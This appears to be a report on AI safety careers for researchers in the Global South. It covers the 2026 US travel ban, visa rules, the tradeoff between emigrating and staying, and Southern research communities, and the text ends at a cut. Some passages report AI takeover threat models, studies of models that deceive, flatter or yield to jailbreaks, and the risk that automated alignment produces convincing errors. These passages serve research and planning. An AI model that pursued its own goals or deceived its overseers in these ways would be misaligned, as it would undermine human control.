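On 16 December 2025, President Trump signed a proclamation that widened an earlier travel ban to 39 countries, effective 1 January 2026. According to NAFSA, an American association for international education, the proclamation bars people from 19 of these countries from entering on almost every kind of visa. For most of the other 20, it suspends permanent immigration and the B, F, M and J visas, which cover business trips, tourism, study and exchange visits. The ban was still in place on 1 September 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations'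 *A Guide to Trump’s Travel Ban and Visa Pause, by Country*, and *Full List* (Taiwo, 2026) still included it among current restrictions on 30 November.

The ban affects the South unevenly. It covers 26 African countries, but not Kenya, Ghana or South Africa. Nigeria, Senegal, Tanzania, Zambia and Zimbabwe are on the partial list. In Latin America, the ban covers Cuba and Venezuela but not Brazil, Argentina, Chile or Peru. It does not cover India.

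The American government justified Nigeria's inclusion by citing armed groups that make it hard to screen travellers, and the 11.9 percent of Nigerian students and exchange visitors who had overstayed their visas. It does not give individual researchers credit for being likely to leave on time.

The ban's exceptions mostly help people who have already left or who have a second nationality. According to NAFSA, the ban doesn't apply to permanent residents of the United States or to dual nationals traveling on a passport from an unlisted country. It also exempts anyone who was in the United States or held a valid visa when it took effect. A Nigerian doctoral student already at Stanford could therefore join MATS far more easily than one in Ibadan.

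The partial ban also doesn't cover the H-1B visa for skilled workers or the O-1 visa for people of extraordinary ability, although consular officers have orders to shorten the validity of any temporary visas they still issue to people from the listed countries. So a Nigerian may still qualify for a visa to work in San Francisco, but can't get the exchange visa for a 12-week fellowship that might have led to the job.

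The Trump administration introduced a $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas. A federal judge ruled for 20 states that had challenged it (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*, June 2026), and an appeals court refused to revive it (Chowdhury, *Trump administration loses appeal over $100,000 H-1B visa fee*, July 2026). The administration renewed the fee in September anyway (Anderson, *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*, 2026), and it is now due to end in September 2027 (Legal 500, *Business Immigration Monthly*, 2026).

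Meanwhile, the government is trying to introduce a similar charge through ordinary rule-making. The Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposes $103,265 for each petition that counts towards the yearly limit on these visas. Universities are exempt from that limit, so they would not pay the fee. A large AI company could pay it for someone it badly wanted, but a think tank with ten employees would probably hire somebody else.

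Another policy caused a lot of alarm but had little to do with fellowships, because it did not apply to temporary visas such as the J-1. In January 2026, the State Department stopped issuing immigrant visas, which are for permanent settlement, to people from 75 countries, including Brazil. On 21 August, a federal court in New York struck this down in *Catholic Legal Immigration Network v. Rubio*, a case that the law firm Fredrikson summarises. The judge found that the secretary of state had exceeded his authority, according to PBS News' *Federal judge vacates Trump policy that suspended processing of immigration visas* (2026). The administration then paused immigrant visa appointments worldwide to train consular staff. That pause, which the Council on Foreign Relations expected to end by mid-September, did not apply to J-1 visas either.

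Courts have also helped people who are already in the country. Stony Brook University's *Court Orders Changes to USCIS Application Processing* (2026) explains that a June 2026 ruling stopped the immigration service from delaying applications only because the applicant came from a travel-ban country. This matters to a Nigerian student who wants permission to work at a safety organisation after graduating. In September, another judge temporarily blocked a rule that would have limited student and exchange visas to four years, according to Washington State University's *Temporary Injunction on Duration of Status for International Students*. The rule would have inconvenienced doctoral students, who often need more than four years, but would not have affected fellows on 12-week programmes.

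Even researchers the ban doesn't cover may have to travel to apply for a visa. On 1 August 2026, the United States ended routine visa services at 25 of its posts in Africa and moved the work to 20 regional hubs. The Foreign Service Journal's *Visa Processing in Africa Reduced to 20 Hubs* (2026) reports that people with appointments at the affected posts had to rebook by the end of July or lose the fees they had paid.

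Most of the 25 posts named in the State Department's *Realignment of U.S. Visa Services in Africa to Regional Hubs* are in countries already covered by the travel ban. But Botswana, Namibia, Mozambique, Madagascar, Guinea, Lesotho and Eswatini aren't on the ban list, and none has a hub. A researcher in Gaborone can legally get a J-1 visa, but must first pay for a trip abroad to apply and may be refused. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Consolidated visa services in Africa* warns students to expect delays and higher costs.

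### Is London a way round?

MATS tells applicants who have trouble getting an American visa that it can probably support them at its London office, but that it offers no visa support there. This helps fellows who are already free to live and work in Britain. Those who aren't are the most likely to need the London office, and they have to find a legal way into the country on their own.

Other British programmes, such as ERA and GovAI, offer more help with visas. GovAI sponsors three-month temporary work visas, and applicants have to stay in the country where they applied while they wait for a decision, according to Opportunities for Everyone's *Applications are now open for the fully funded GovAI Summer Fellowship 2026*. GovAI planned to choose its winter 2027 participants in October for a start on 18 January, which leaves about three months for the paperwork.

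Britain has also become stricter in 2026. Taiwo reports that it has restricted student visa applications from some African countries. GovAI's fellows come on work visas, but a researcher who planned to enter the field through a British master's degree could lose that option.

London is a realistic destination for a Nigerian living in Nigeria only if the organisation there will sponsor a visa. Applying to GovAI or ERA from the start would be more sensible than counting on MATS to arrange a transfer.

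### Three applicants for the same place

Three researchers with the same skills and test scores live in Ibadan, Nairobi and São Paulo. Each has one passport and no American visa. In mid-November 2026, MATS offers each of them a place in Berkeley starting on 19 January, about nine weeks later.

The Brazilian can apply for a J-1 visa to go to Berkeley. Brazil was among the 75 countries in the January visa freeze, which never covered exchange visits but may have frightened off some applicants. The consular officer could still refuse the visa, or the appointment might come too late.

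The Kenyan is in almost the same legal position. A copy of the State Department's guidance lists Nairobi as one of the 20 hubs, so the Kenyan can interview without travelling abroad. The queue may be longer now because the hubs have taken over the work of 25 other posts. The Kenyan should probably book the interview on the day the offer arrives.

The Nigerian fellow can't get a J-1 visa, because the proclamation suspends exchange visas for Nigerians wherever they apply. The embassy in Abuja has stopped routine visa work, and applying at the consulate in Lagos, which still does it, wouldn't help. The fellow can go to the London office only with a British visa, which MATS won't help to obtain.

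That leaves remote work, which MATS decides case by case, based mainly on the mentor's preference. Berkeley is nine hours behind Ibadan in January, so a 9 a.m. meeting in California is at 6 p.m. in Nigeria, and afternoon meetings are at night. The Nigerian would still have a mentor and a research manager, but conversations with other fellows and researchers, which MATS considers a core part of the programme, would be much harder to have.

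The disadvantage may last beyond April. The MATS extension can also be remote, but it depends on the endorsement of a mentor who would have met the Nigerian only online. The disadvantage may also start earlier, because mentors rank applicants before anyone applies for a visa. A mentor who wants the whole team to work together in person has a reason to rank the Brazilian or the Kenyan higher. The Nigerian would then receive an ordinary rejection, and couldn't know that the travel ban had contributed to it.

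## Does leaving do more to reduce risk than staying?

Of the three researchers with offers from Berkeley, the Brazilian and the Kenyan can probably go. Either could instead stay home and spend the next ten years teaching, doing research and advising officials. If reducing catastrophic risk matters more to both of them than salary, family or where they would like to live, they would want to know which choice reduces it more.

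### What there is to gain by going

A few companies make many of the decisions that matter most. Paul Christiano, who developed the standard method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he argued, as a private citizen, that AI developers should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. According to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), Christiano thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one. An engineer at either company therefore has a small part in that decision that an engineer in Lima does not have.

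Employees of these companies can also study a model before its release, using more computing power than any university in Latin America or Africa has. They work near people who have been doing safety research for a decade, while Latin America has few senior safety researchers. For a 23-year-old, good supervision may matter more than computing power because it improves all their later work.

A reader who commented on the Brazilian map of Latin American safety work had compared the options for people starting their careers in Chile. The reader found that people strongly prefer local projects, generally without a strong case that these would have much impact. With some regret, the reader thought that most of the best opportunities are in the United States, China, Britain and the European Union. A comment of a few lines can't prove this, but it gives people who stay a reason to explain how their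 work would reduce the risk.

### Who would do the work otherwise?

The argument for staying starts from counterfactual impact, which is the difference a person makes compared with what would have happened without them. If a Brazilian researcher declines a place in Berkeley, the mentor can take someone else. If that person is nearly as good, the researcher's decision changes little, however important the research is. In Brazil, there may be nobody else to do the work the researcher could do, such as founding Latin America's first permanent technical safety laboratory.

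But some work is neglected because it isn't worth much, so the person who stays needs a project that is useful as well as neglected. A safety course in a city where its graduates can't find safety jobs may achieve very little, even if nobody else would have taught it.

Some useful work also depends on local standing. Nigerian officials already see existential risk as somebody else's problem, and a Nigerian writing to them from a London think tank might confirm that impression. They are more likely to listen to Oladimeji, who lives in Nigeria and regularly discusses AI with them. People who emigrate can lose this standing within a few years, as ministers and other contacts leave their jobs.

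The Brazilian organiser who described the field's early crises gave two warnings that complicate both arguments. The first was that the most talented people would find openings abroad anyway, so a local programme that trains them may get credit for careers it did little to cause. The second was that some people who left a poorer country for a fellowship because they found AI safety arguments convincing ended up at AI laboratories doing capabilities research, which makes models more powerful. The organiser offered this as an anecdote, without saying how many people were involved, and added that the line between safety and capabilities research is often unclear.

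### What economists know about emigration

Economists have argued about skilled emigration since the 1960s. *Globalization, Brain Drain, and Development* (Docquier and Rapoport, 2012) reviews the debate. The first economists to study it thought emigration did poor countries little harm, partly because everyone can benefit from the knowledge emigrants produce. In the 1970s, Jagdish Bhagwati and others replied that rich countries were gaining at the expense of poor ones. From the late 1990s, a third group suggested that the chance to leave could increase the number of educated people who stay.

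Emigration can leave a country with more educated people when students take a degree in the hope of leaving and most of them never go. One study of 127 developing countries estimated that doubling the rate of skilled emigration raised the educated share of people born in a country by about 5 percent after ten years and 23 percent in the long run. Those figures include the people who left. After subtracting them, more countries lost educated people than gained them, although the developing world as a whole gained. The countries that gained usually had few graduates to begin with and lost fewer than a fifth of them.

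By this measure, Brazil is better able to withstand emigration than Kenya. In 2000, about 2 percent of Brazil's graduates lived in rich OECD countries, compared with 38.5 percent of Kenya's. The study estimated modest gains for Brazil, India and China, and significant losses for many small and medium-sized African countries. But it compared countries that differ in many other ways, and Docquier and Rapoport accept that such comparisons can always be disputed.

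Newer studies use sudden policy changes to better identify the effects of emigration. Batista, Han and colleagues (2025) review these studies in *Brain drain or brain gain?* and are fairly optimistic. When the United States offered more visas to foreign nurses in the early 2000s, private colleges in the Philippines expanded their nursing courses, and one study estimated that for each nurse who left, nine new ones qualified. The raw totals for 2000 to 2006 give a ratio nearer four to one, but the country still ended up with more nurses than before.

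Research can benefit too. When a scientist trained in the United States returned to Africa, colleagues who had never left published 12 percent more. But Batista and colleagues warn that most of the evidence comes from large middle-income countries such as India, Mexico and the Philippines. Poorer countries have fewer colleges that can expand to meet demand.

### Are emigrants a bank of knowledge?

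Agrawal, Kapur and colleagues (2011), in *Brain drain or brain bank?*, asked whether Indian inventors learn more from compatriots at home or abroad. They took 793 patents from India, filed from 1981 to 2000, and paired each earlier patent these cited with an uncited one of the same age and technology. They checked whether the cited patents were more likely than the uncited ones to come from India, or from inventors abroad with Indian surnames.

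One study found that knowledge was 81 percent more likely to reach an Indian inventor from someone in India than from an unconnected foreigner. For a member of the Indian diaspora, the advantage was only 14 percent.

To work out what this means for emigration, they wrote *c* for the first premium and *d* for the second, and added up all the knowledge reaching inventors in India. If there are *N* Indian inventors in total and *Z* foreign ones, having some inventors abroad increases that sum only when, roughly,

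*d* > 1 + 2*c* + *Z*/*N*.

With *c* at 0.81, the diaspora premium would have to be above 262 percent even if there were no foreigners to learn from. The threshold is so high because the sum covers only people living in India, so an inventor who leaves is lost both as a neighbour to learn from and as a learner.

For the most important inventions, measured as the most-cited 5 percent of patents, the diaspora premium rose to about 100 percent and the advantage of being in India was no longer statistically significant. This group included only 38 patents, so the estimate is uncertain. In computers and communications, the category closest to AI, being in the same country gave no clear advantage.

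The people who left were also unusually good inventors. Patents by inventors who later emigrated received an average of 18 citations, compared with about two for patents by those who stayed. This sample was also small, with 22 patents by future emigrants.

Many researchers who emigrate do not return. *Scientific mobility patterns of Indian researchers* (2025) followed 97,308 researchers who began their careers in India. About 28 percent moved abroad, and 27 percent of those had returned by the end of the study, typically 12 to 14 years into their careers. The study covered researchers in general, so AI researchers may move and return at quite different rates.

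### What applies to a field this small?

The Filipino result depended on thousands of students and on colleges that could take them. AI safety has about 1,100 full-time workers worldwide, so a student in Ibadan who prepares for a safety job is taking a much bigger gamble than a student nurse in Manila. A student who didn't get a safety job could still use the skills, since an engineer who can test an AI model can work for a bank or a hospital. But that would add to Nigeria's supply of engineers without adding to its safety research.

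National averages also don't show how much a single departure can matter. Losing one inventor would have little effect on India, but one organiser estimated that at most ten people in Africa do AI safety work. If so, a single emigrant could be a tenth of the field and the only available supervisor for several students.

The biggest difference is what counts as a benefit. Agrawal and colleagues counted knowledge in India because they wanted to know how emigration affects India. A method that keeps frontier models under control would protect people in Lagos as well as San Francisco, so an emigrant's work in Berkeley counts too. Emigration therefore looks much better for reducing catastrophic risk than for Indian innovation. The first economists' point about knowledge that benefits everyone fits AI safety better than it fits most industries.

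### A worked comparison

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows where the Brazilian's decision turns. It measures useful safety work in arbitrary units over ten years.

In Berkeley, the Brazilian researcher would produce 10 units a year, or 100 over ten years. There is a 70 percent chance that somebody equally good would otherwise take the post, so going adds 30 units on average. In São Paulo, without good computers or senior colleagues, the researcher would produce 2 units a year, or 20 over ten years. There is a 10 percent chance that somebody else would otherwise do that work, so staying adds 18 units on average.

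The Brazilian could also train people at home who would not otherwise have entered the field. Suppose each adds an average of 4 units over the ten years, allowing for late starts and dropouts. Staying then matches leaving if the Brazilian trains three people, because 18 + (3 × 4) = 30.

The table shows how many people the Brazilian would have to train if each assumption were a fifth lower or higher.

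| Assumption | Starting value | Break-even if a fifth lower | Break-even if a fifth higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly output abroad | 10 units | 1.5 people | 4.5 people |
| Chance that someone equally good takes the post abroad | 70% | 6.5 people | None; staying is already better |
| Yearly output at home | 2 units | 3.9 people | 2.1 people |
| Chance that someone equally good does the work at home | 10% | 2.9 people | 3.1 people |
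| Value of each person trained | 4 units | 3.8 people | 2.5 people |

The chance that someone else would take the Northern post matters most, but it is hard for an applicant to know. A mentor could tell the Brazilian how far ahead of the next candidate they were, so it would be worth asking. The calculation slightly understates the value of leaving, because if the Brazilian takes the post, the person who would have had it may do safety work somewhere else.

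If the organiser is right about capabilities research, leaving could be worth much less. Suppose one in five people who emigrate for safety work end up making models more powerful instead, and each does as much harm as their safety work would have done good. The average value of leaving then falls from 30 units to 18, the same as staying and training nobody. No one has measured the true share, so fellowships could help by publishing how many of their former fellows now do capabilities research.

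### If there are only a few years left

Ten years may be too long a planning period. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), a Forbes Australia report, describes a November 2026 talk in Toronto where Christiano warned of a "high risk" that AI would take over within three years. He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would run the world as people do now. Anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the American military (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). Christiano later put the risk at about 10 percent over the next year, and higher if developers race ahead without precautions.

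If the risk stayed at 10 percent every year, which Christiano did not claim, the chance of avoiding a takeover for ten years would be about 35 percent. A laboratory in São Paulo that did its first important work in 2036 would then be worth about a third as much as in a safe world. Latin America's short record, which includes two closed training programmes, gives little reason to expect faster results.

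Over three years instead of ten, going abroad adds 9 units and staying adds 5.4. If each trainee contributes only half a unit in that time, the Brazilian researcher would have to train more than seven people to make staying worthwhile, rather than three over ten years. Going abroad to learn and coming home later also fails on this timescale, since the Indian researchers who returned mostly did so more than a decade into their careers.

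But a newcomer can't do much in three years in Berkeley either. The fellowship ends in April 2027, or as late as spring 2028 with an extension. By the time the Brazilian started a permanent job, about half of Christiano's three years would be over.

Short timelines are therefore a reason for people to do work they are already good at. Christiano thinks AI companies need at least several months, and possibly a year, to fix their security, so an experienced security engineer from Nairobi who could start at one of them in January should probably go. A Kenyan official who already has a minister's trust, which is rare, would be giving it up to become a beginner in California.

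Even on Christiano's figures, the world has a good chance of getting through the next few years. If it does, it will need people and institutions that took a decade to develop. The field can prepare for both cases by having some people work on each, but each researcher still has to choose between them.

### When AI agents do the junior work

Many junior safety researchers spend their days devising ways to make a model behave better, training the model and measuring the result. AI agents can now do much of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents try to fix ten faults in small open-weight models, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get round safety rules. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one specialised chip, checked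 the score and tried again.

Twenty-eight researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea for one of seven of these faults. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers received $150. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

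The contest was uneven, because the people had to submit their ideas without testing them, while the agents' winning score was the best of about 150 attempts. The agents also worked only on faults that tests can already measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much alignment research, meaning work on making AI systems do what people intend, has no such tests. In that research, agents could produce convincing results with errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A laboratory might then be confident that a dangerous model was safe.

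All this lowers the value of going abroad for a junior post that consists of improving test scores. The most important factor in the comparison was the chance that someone equally good would otherwise do the work, and that chance is close to certain if a program can do it for $4 an hour. Posts that involve judging whether a result is right, or deciding what to test, keep more of their value. But people usually learn that judgement in junior posts, so a fellowship may still be worth taking for the training.

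The same change makes some research easier to do at home. In the main experiments, five agents worked on each fault for at most 48 hours. That comes to less than $1,000 in model fees, plus the cost of the chips, and a group in Buenos Aires could raise that much.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 correct an early, unreleased version of a stronger Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 percent on a safety audit, compared with 72 percent for the released version. Only people with access to Anthropic's unreleased models could repeat this experiment.

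Christiano expects automation to go much further. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises an interview in which Christiano said no single current approach had a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control, and hoped that AI systems would find the answer themselves. If AI systems do that work, the most valuable people would be those who can check it or persuade a company to slow down. Most jobs of this kind are in the North, but few are open to newcomers.

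### Helping from abroad

A researcher who emigrates can still support the field at home. Someone with a job in London can supervise a student in Ibadan, write a reference that the student's lecturers can't, or advise a ministry drafting an AI law.

In the worked comparison, an emigrant who spent a tenth of their time on this would lose 3 of the 30 units gained by leaving. Bringing one extra person into the field over ten years would add 4 units, more than offsetting the loss.

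Emigrants may need more than goodwill to maintain these ties. Indian researchers who settle abroad have, on average, 11 to 17 percent of their co-authors in India. The patents suggest that a shared employer helps a great deal. Inventors in India who worked for multinational companies were especially likely to cite Indian colleagues at the same company's offices abroad. When Agrawal and colleagues accounted for this, the rest of the diaspora effect was no longer statistically significant. An emigrant who persuades a London organisation to hire two people in Nairobi may therefore do more for research in Kenya than one who gives a guest lecture there every year.

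Leaving can also break the connections that an emigrant hoped to keep. After eastern European countries joined the European Union, researchers with international contacts moved west, and the countries they left collaborated less across borders. One explanation is that those collaborations had depended on the researchers who left. Visits home help, but a Nigerian who goes home after an American visa has expired may be unable to get another.

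An emigrant's help can also lead others to leave sooner. Someone who works in London knows about jobs in London and will recommend students for them. The students may welcome this, but the group in Ibadan then loses its best members as fast as it trains them. An emigrant who wants to strengthen that group could offer paid projects that students can do from Nigeria, or help one of them raise money for a salary there.

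People at home can make such help easier to give by asking for specific things. Another commenter on the Brazilian map, a Brazilian who had worked on AI's effects for about three years, found the country's AI debate so unfocused that trying to follow it was paralysing. They had considered helping local projects now and then, but needed "very specific asks". A group in São Paulo would probably get more help from Brazilians abroad by asking one of them to review a particular paper by Friday than by inviting them all to support AI safety in Brazil.

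## Can a research community be built in the South?

A researcher who has emigrated to London can review papers from a São Paulo group only if such a group exists. People have tried to start these groups in three ways. Some set up their own at home, usually around a university. Northern organisations have begun to hold research fellowships in Southern cities. Hackathons require the least commitment and introduce hundreds of beginners to research over a weekend. All three attract good people, but it has been much harder to give them a reason to stay once the course, fellowship or hackathon is over.

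### From a bootcamp to a scholarship in Buenos Aires

The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH), the largest AI safety community in Latin America, grew out of a student's trip to Brazil. Eitan Sprejer, then studying for a master's degree in physics, went there for an AI safety bootcamp called ML4Good. Back in Buenos Aires, Sprejer ran a 12-week course that gathered about 20 active members. BAISH dates from 2024 and now has more than 250 people in its WhatsApp group. Its monthly events draw 50 to 80 people, about half of them new each time.

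The introductory course lasts 13 weeks and ends with a small project. BAISH's *Our Programs* lists the weekly workshop on rebuilding papers in code and a club where members present papers every other Thursday. Research sprints come next, followed by AISAR, a six-month scholarship for advanced students who can spend 20 hours a week on a safety project.

The AISAR scholarship had six scholars in its first edition, in the second half of 2025, and has places for 15 in the next. According to Good Ventures' *AI Safety Argentina* (2025), it belongs to the University of Buenos Aires' Institute of Computer Science, pairs students with established researchers there, and should also encourage the university to do more safety research. This pairing is a sensible way around the shortage of senior safety researchers, because a professor of software engineering can teach a student to design an experiment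 without having worked on AI safety.

AISAR's organisers bring in the missing expertise themselves. One organiser, Iván Arcuschin, earned a doctorate in computer science in Buenos Aires and then joined MATS, so AISAR's students can learn from someone who has been through a Northern fellowship. The other, Martinez Suñé, invited a university mailing list to an online talk by Nora Ammann of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (Martinez Suñé, 2025, *Seminario AISAR*).

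BAISH reports that it helped five members into full-time AI safety jobs and 20 into outside fellowships and training programmes, though the five include BAISH's own directors. The programmes it lists add up to at least 25 places, so some members must have attended more than one. Eight of those places were at ML4Good, which is closer to a course than to a research post. This is still a good result for a volunteer group that has taught about 80 people in two years. Nobody knows how many of these members would have got in without BAISH, since a strong student in Buenos Aires can apply to most of the same programmes directly.

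BAISH's publication list has seven items, all from the second half of 2025 or just before it. Three are hackathon reports, two are preprints, one is a conference workshop paper and one is a master's thesis. One of the hackathon reports won first place for finding four ways around a proposed moratorium on superintelligence and suggesting ten amendments to close them. BAISH's two co-founders, Sprejer and Luca De Leo, wrote or co-wrote everything except the thesis, so the group's research record in that period depended heavily on them. It will look much stronger if some of AISAR's 15 new scholars publish without them.

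### A university group that the map overlooked

*Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety* says that no university in the region has a group running the technical safety agenda "as Anthropic, METR, or Apollo would recognize it". (METR and Apollo Research are Northern organisations that test AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour.) The University of Buenos Aires may have such a group in FAIR (Frontier Artificial Intelligence Research), which has led two papers on AI debate with members of BAISH and researchers from other Argentine universities. The map mentions debate research from Buenos Aires but credits it to the community around BAISH.

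Debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. The method should work if it is easier to refute a lie than to tell one convincingly.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. The researchers collected 300 questions and kept the 145 on which four models gave the same answer however the question was worded. Before each debate, they described a judge whose outlook clashed with a model's own view, then asked the model to choose a side to defend. The models tended to choose the judge's side, yet they were more persuasive when they argued for their own view. When debaters took turns, the second speaker had an advantage.

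A year later, Carro, Mester and colleagues had the debaters write at the same time to avoid that problem (*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 2026). They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements on ten subjects that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over each pair in three short turns. The 507 human participants answered before and after the debate, and about half of them started with a false belief about the general subject.

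People who judged debates alone were right 41 percent of the time before reading the debate and 58 percent after. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy fell from 51 to 49 percent. Pooling several people's votes and giving more weight to confident ones raised accuracy from 46 to 65 percent. Debate helped AI judges less consistently. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent, but most other commercial models showed no clear gain when the researchers hadn't planted a belief in them first, and all three small open-weight models got worse, one significantly.

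The human result is encouraging but modest. People who read debates finished only somewhat above chance, and because they started below it, they had more room to improve than people who heard one adviser. The team also wrote the statements without having experts check them. Still, NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted the paper, and Northern laboratories care a great deal about whether AI systems can safely supervise other AI systems.

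FAIR's work shows that the map's claim is too broad. A Latin American university does have a group doing technical safety research, and the group's second paper corrects for a flaw that its first one revealed. According to the map, work done in weekend sprints never builds up into a programme in this way. FAIR doesn't seem to have a laboratory's permanent safety posts or computing power. A Brazilian AI governance centre and a programme for student groups paid for the 2026 paper, and at an event in Switzerland the team won free use of Anthropic's models. Fourteen of the 17 authors list an Argentine institution, but the lead author also has an affiliation in Genoa, and one of the two senior advisers works in Spain.

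### Kenya and South Africa

In Kenya, the ILINA Program takes recent African graduates through a seminar and then a research project with a mentor. ILINA sets the research questions itself. For its 2025 junior fellows, they included how existing legal standards could help prevent a catastrophe, how to make Southern governments more concerned about existential risk, and what those governments could do to influence AI's development.

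Hountondji complained that African scholars collect data for other people's theories. ILINA's fellows are doing something different, since a lawyer in Nairobi is better placed than one in London to say what would persuade a Kenyan ministry. But all their topics concern catastrophic or existential risk, so a graduate who wanted to study police cameras would have to go elsewhere. ILINA says its people have gone on to top fellowships and leading governance organisations, but it gives no numbers, so its record is hard to compare with BAISH's.

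*Fund a fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, published by AI Safety South Africa in Cape Town, credits the organization's founder, Leo Hyams, with helping at least ten people change careers, including a MATS fellow and an engineer at BlueDot. Two of the organization's introductory courses each had more than 100 participants. Hyams also led a team of four that completed four research bounties for the British AI Security Institute. Work like this lets people do demanding technical research without leaving Cape Town, although the client chooses the questions.

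The group works with the University of Cape Town's AI Initiative, and in March 2026 it held a workshop at Stellenbosch University with the university's Policy Innovation Lab. The estimate that at most ten people in Africa do AI safety work now looks low if the group's staff and ILINA's fellows are counted, unless it covers only experienced full-time researchers. Nigeria, where Oladimeji's courses mostly reach beginners, is at roughly the stage Buenos Aires was at in 2024.

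### Two programmes that closed

Brazilians founded Condor Camp, which taught university students about catastrophic risk at residential camps. By its own count, 4 percent of those who attended its early camps held AI safety positions, 23 percent were doing some safety research and 25 percent were building communities. Condor Camp also asked participants in the latest of those camps what they would have achieved without it, which few programmes do, and 82 percent thought it unlikely that they would have achieved similar outcomes. People are poor judges of what would have happened otherwise, especially soon after a week they enjoyed, but their answers are better evidence than a satisfaction score.

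In November 2024, Condor took the model to South Africa, where 24 people attended a week-long camp. Eight later applied for entry-level positions or fellowships. All eight passed the first screening, and two reached later stages. Six helped found the first AI safety groups at the universities of the Witwatersrand and Stellenbosch, and two worked on evaluations for the British institute through the Cape Town group.

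Condor also asked participants, before and after the camp, what was keeping them from a career in AI safety. The number who named a lack of knowledge fell from 15 to eight, and fewer people worried about contacts or about not seeing a career path. But the number who worried about funding rose from five to ten. (These figures are rough, because Condor's percentages imply 25 answers from a camp of 24.) The week of teaching had helped with the lack of knowledge, but it had probably also shown participants how people in this field get paid and how few of those salaries were in South Africa.

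Fellows in Mexico's AI Futures Fellowship were to spend eight weeks in January and February 2024 working on a project with a mentor at ITAM, a university in Mexico City, while AI researchers from elsewhere were visiting. Both the fellowship and Condor Camp have since closed.

No public explanation for either closure seems to exist. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety* reports them without giving a cause. A lack of money is an obvious possibility, because both programmes relied on the same American funder. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, supported the Mexican fellowship and made two grants to Condor. A lack of money certainly closed Arkose, which advised professionals who were considering AI safety. It held calls with 311 of them, and 78 percent said the first call had sped up their involvement. It then applied to every major funder in the field, received little feedback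 and shut down. Good survey results therefore don't guarantee a programme's survival, but Arkose's closure doesn't explain those in Brazil and Mexico. Staff turnover is another possibility, since one of Condor's team had left for other projects by the time of the South African camp.

Two former Condor participants wrote a handbook on mechanistic interpretability, which means working out what happens inside an AI model, and got a class on it started at FGV, the institution in Rio de Janeiro where they were studying. It may have helped that other FGV students went to Condor too. According to FGV's *Condor Camp*, students from its school of applied mathematics filled seven of the 17 Brazilian places at the third camp. Seven students from the same school can start asking for a class as soon as they return, without first having to find allies.

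Condor's team also ran an ML4Good bootcamp for Latin American students. If Sprejer attended that bootcamp, a programme that no longer exists helped start the largest community in the region.

### Northern fellowships in Southern cities

From January to April 2026, ten fellows came to Cape Town to study cooperative AI, or how AI systems can work well with one another and with people. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* reports that about one in 100 applicants got in. The fellows' projects included a test of whether AI agents can identify when they should share private information, and a tool for exploring whether agents can represent people's views in a discussion.

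AI Safety South Africa ran the fellowship, but the foundation set the research direction, and the application plan described steering talent into areas the foundation had identified. None of the eight mentors named in the fellowship announcement works in Africa. They are at places such as Google DeepMind, MIT and the University of Toronto. Another hope set out in the plan was that the fellowship would shape Africa's AI safety agenda, so questions chosen by a Northern funder may influence what African researchers study next. This arrangement fits the pattern Alatas described. In its defence, one of the set topics, gradual disempowerment, overlaps with worries about dependency that people in the South have had for decades.

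Most of the ten fellows weren't local. They came from eight countries, of which only South Africa and Sudan are in Africa. Since each country had at least one fellow, at most three fellows were South African and at most four were African. The organisers wanted both an international network and a route for African talent, and those aims compete for the same ten places.

The fellowship's effects on Cape Town could be larger than that. It gave local staff practice in running a full research programme, and one of its research managers, Claude Formanek, was a doctoral student at the University of Cape Town. More than 80 people came to the closing event. PIBBSS, a research organisation that had helped design the fellowship, chose Cape Town for its own winter fellowship, which runs from November 2026 to February 2027.

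PIBBSS planned for about 20 researchers in fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology and philosophy. It accepts people from all countries but aims mainly at those who have doctorates or are studying for one, and its call for applications mentioned no places set aside for Africans. Most people who take an introductory course in Cape Town therefore have little chance of getting in. They could still benefit if the visitors teach, supervise a student or come to local events. Twenty experienced researchers in one city is more than an African safety group normally has around it, but they leave after three months.

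Programmes in Cape Town can also take people who can't get visas to work in Berkeley. AI Safety South Africa says one of its aims is to help researchers who face restrictive visa rules, and PIBBSS offers letters to support short-term visa applications. The Nigerian researcher who can't get an American exchange visa could work in Cape Town with a mentor from MIT, if South Africa let them in.

Singapore is too rich to count as part of the Global South in this report, but it is within a few hours' flight of Manila, Jakarta and Chennai. The Singapore AI Safety Hub (SASH) planned its first fellowship for 21 September to 4 December 2026, so it is too early to know where the fellows will go afterwards. Its mentors include researchers from Oxford and from Tsinghua and Fudan, two leading Chinese universities. A fellow from India or the Philippines could therefore get to know researchers from both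 of their country's main sources of AI safety ideas in one place, which would be difficult in London or Beijing. But fellows have to move to Singapore for the duration, so an engineer from Manila would still be joining somebody else's institution.

### A weekend in 17 cities

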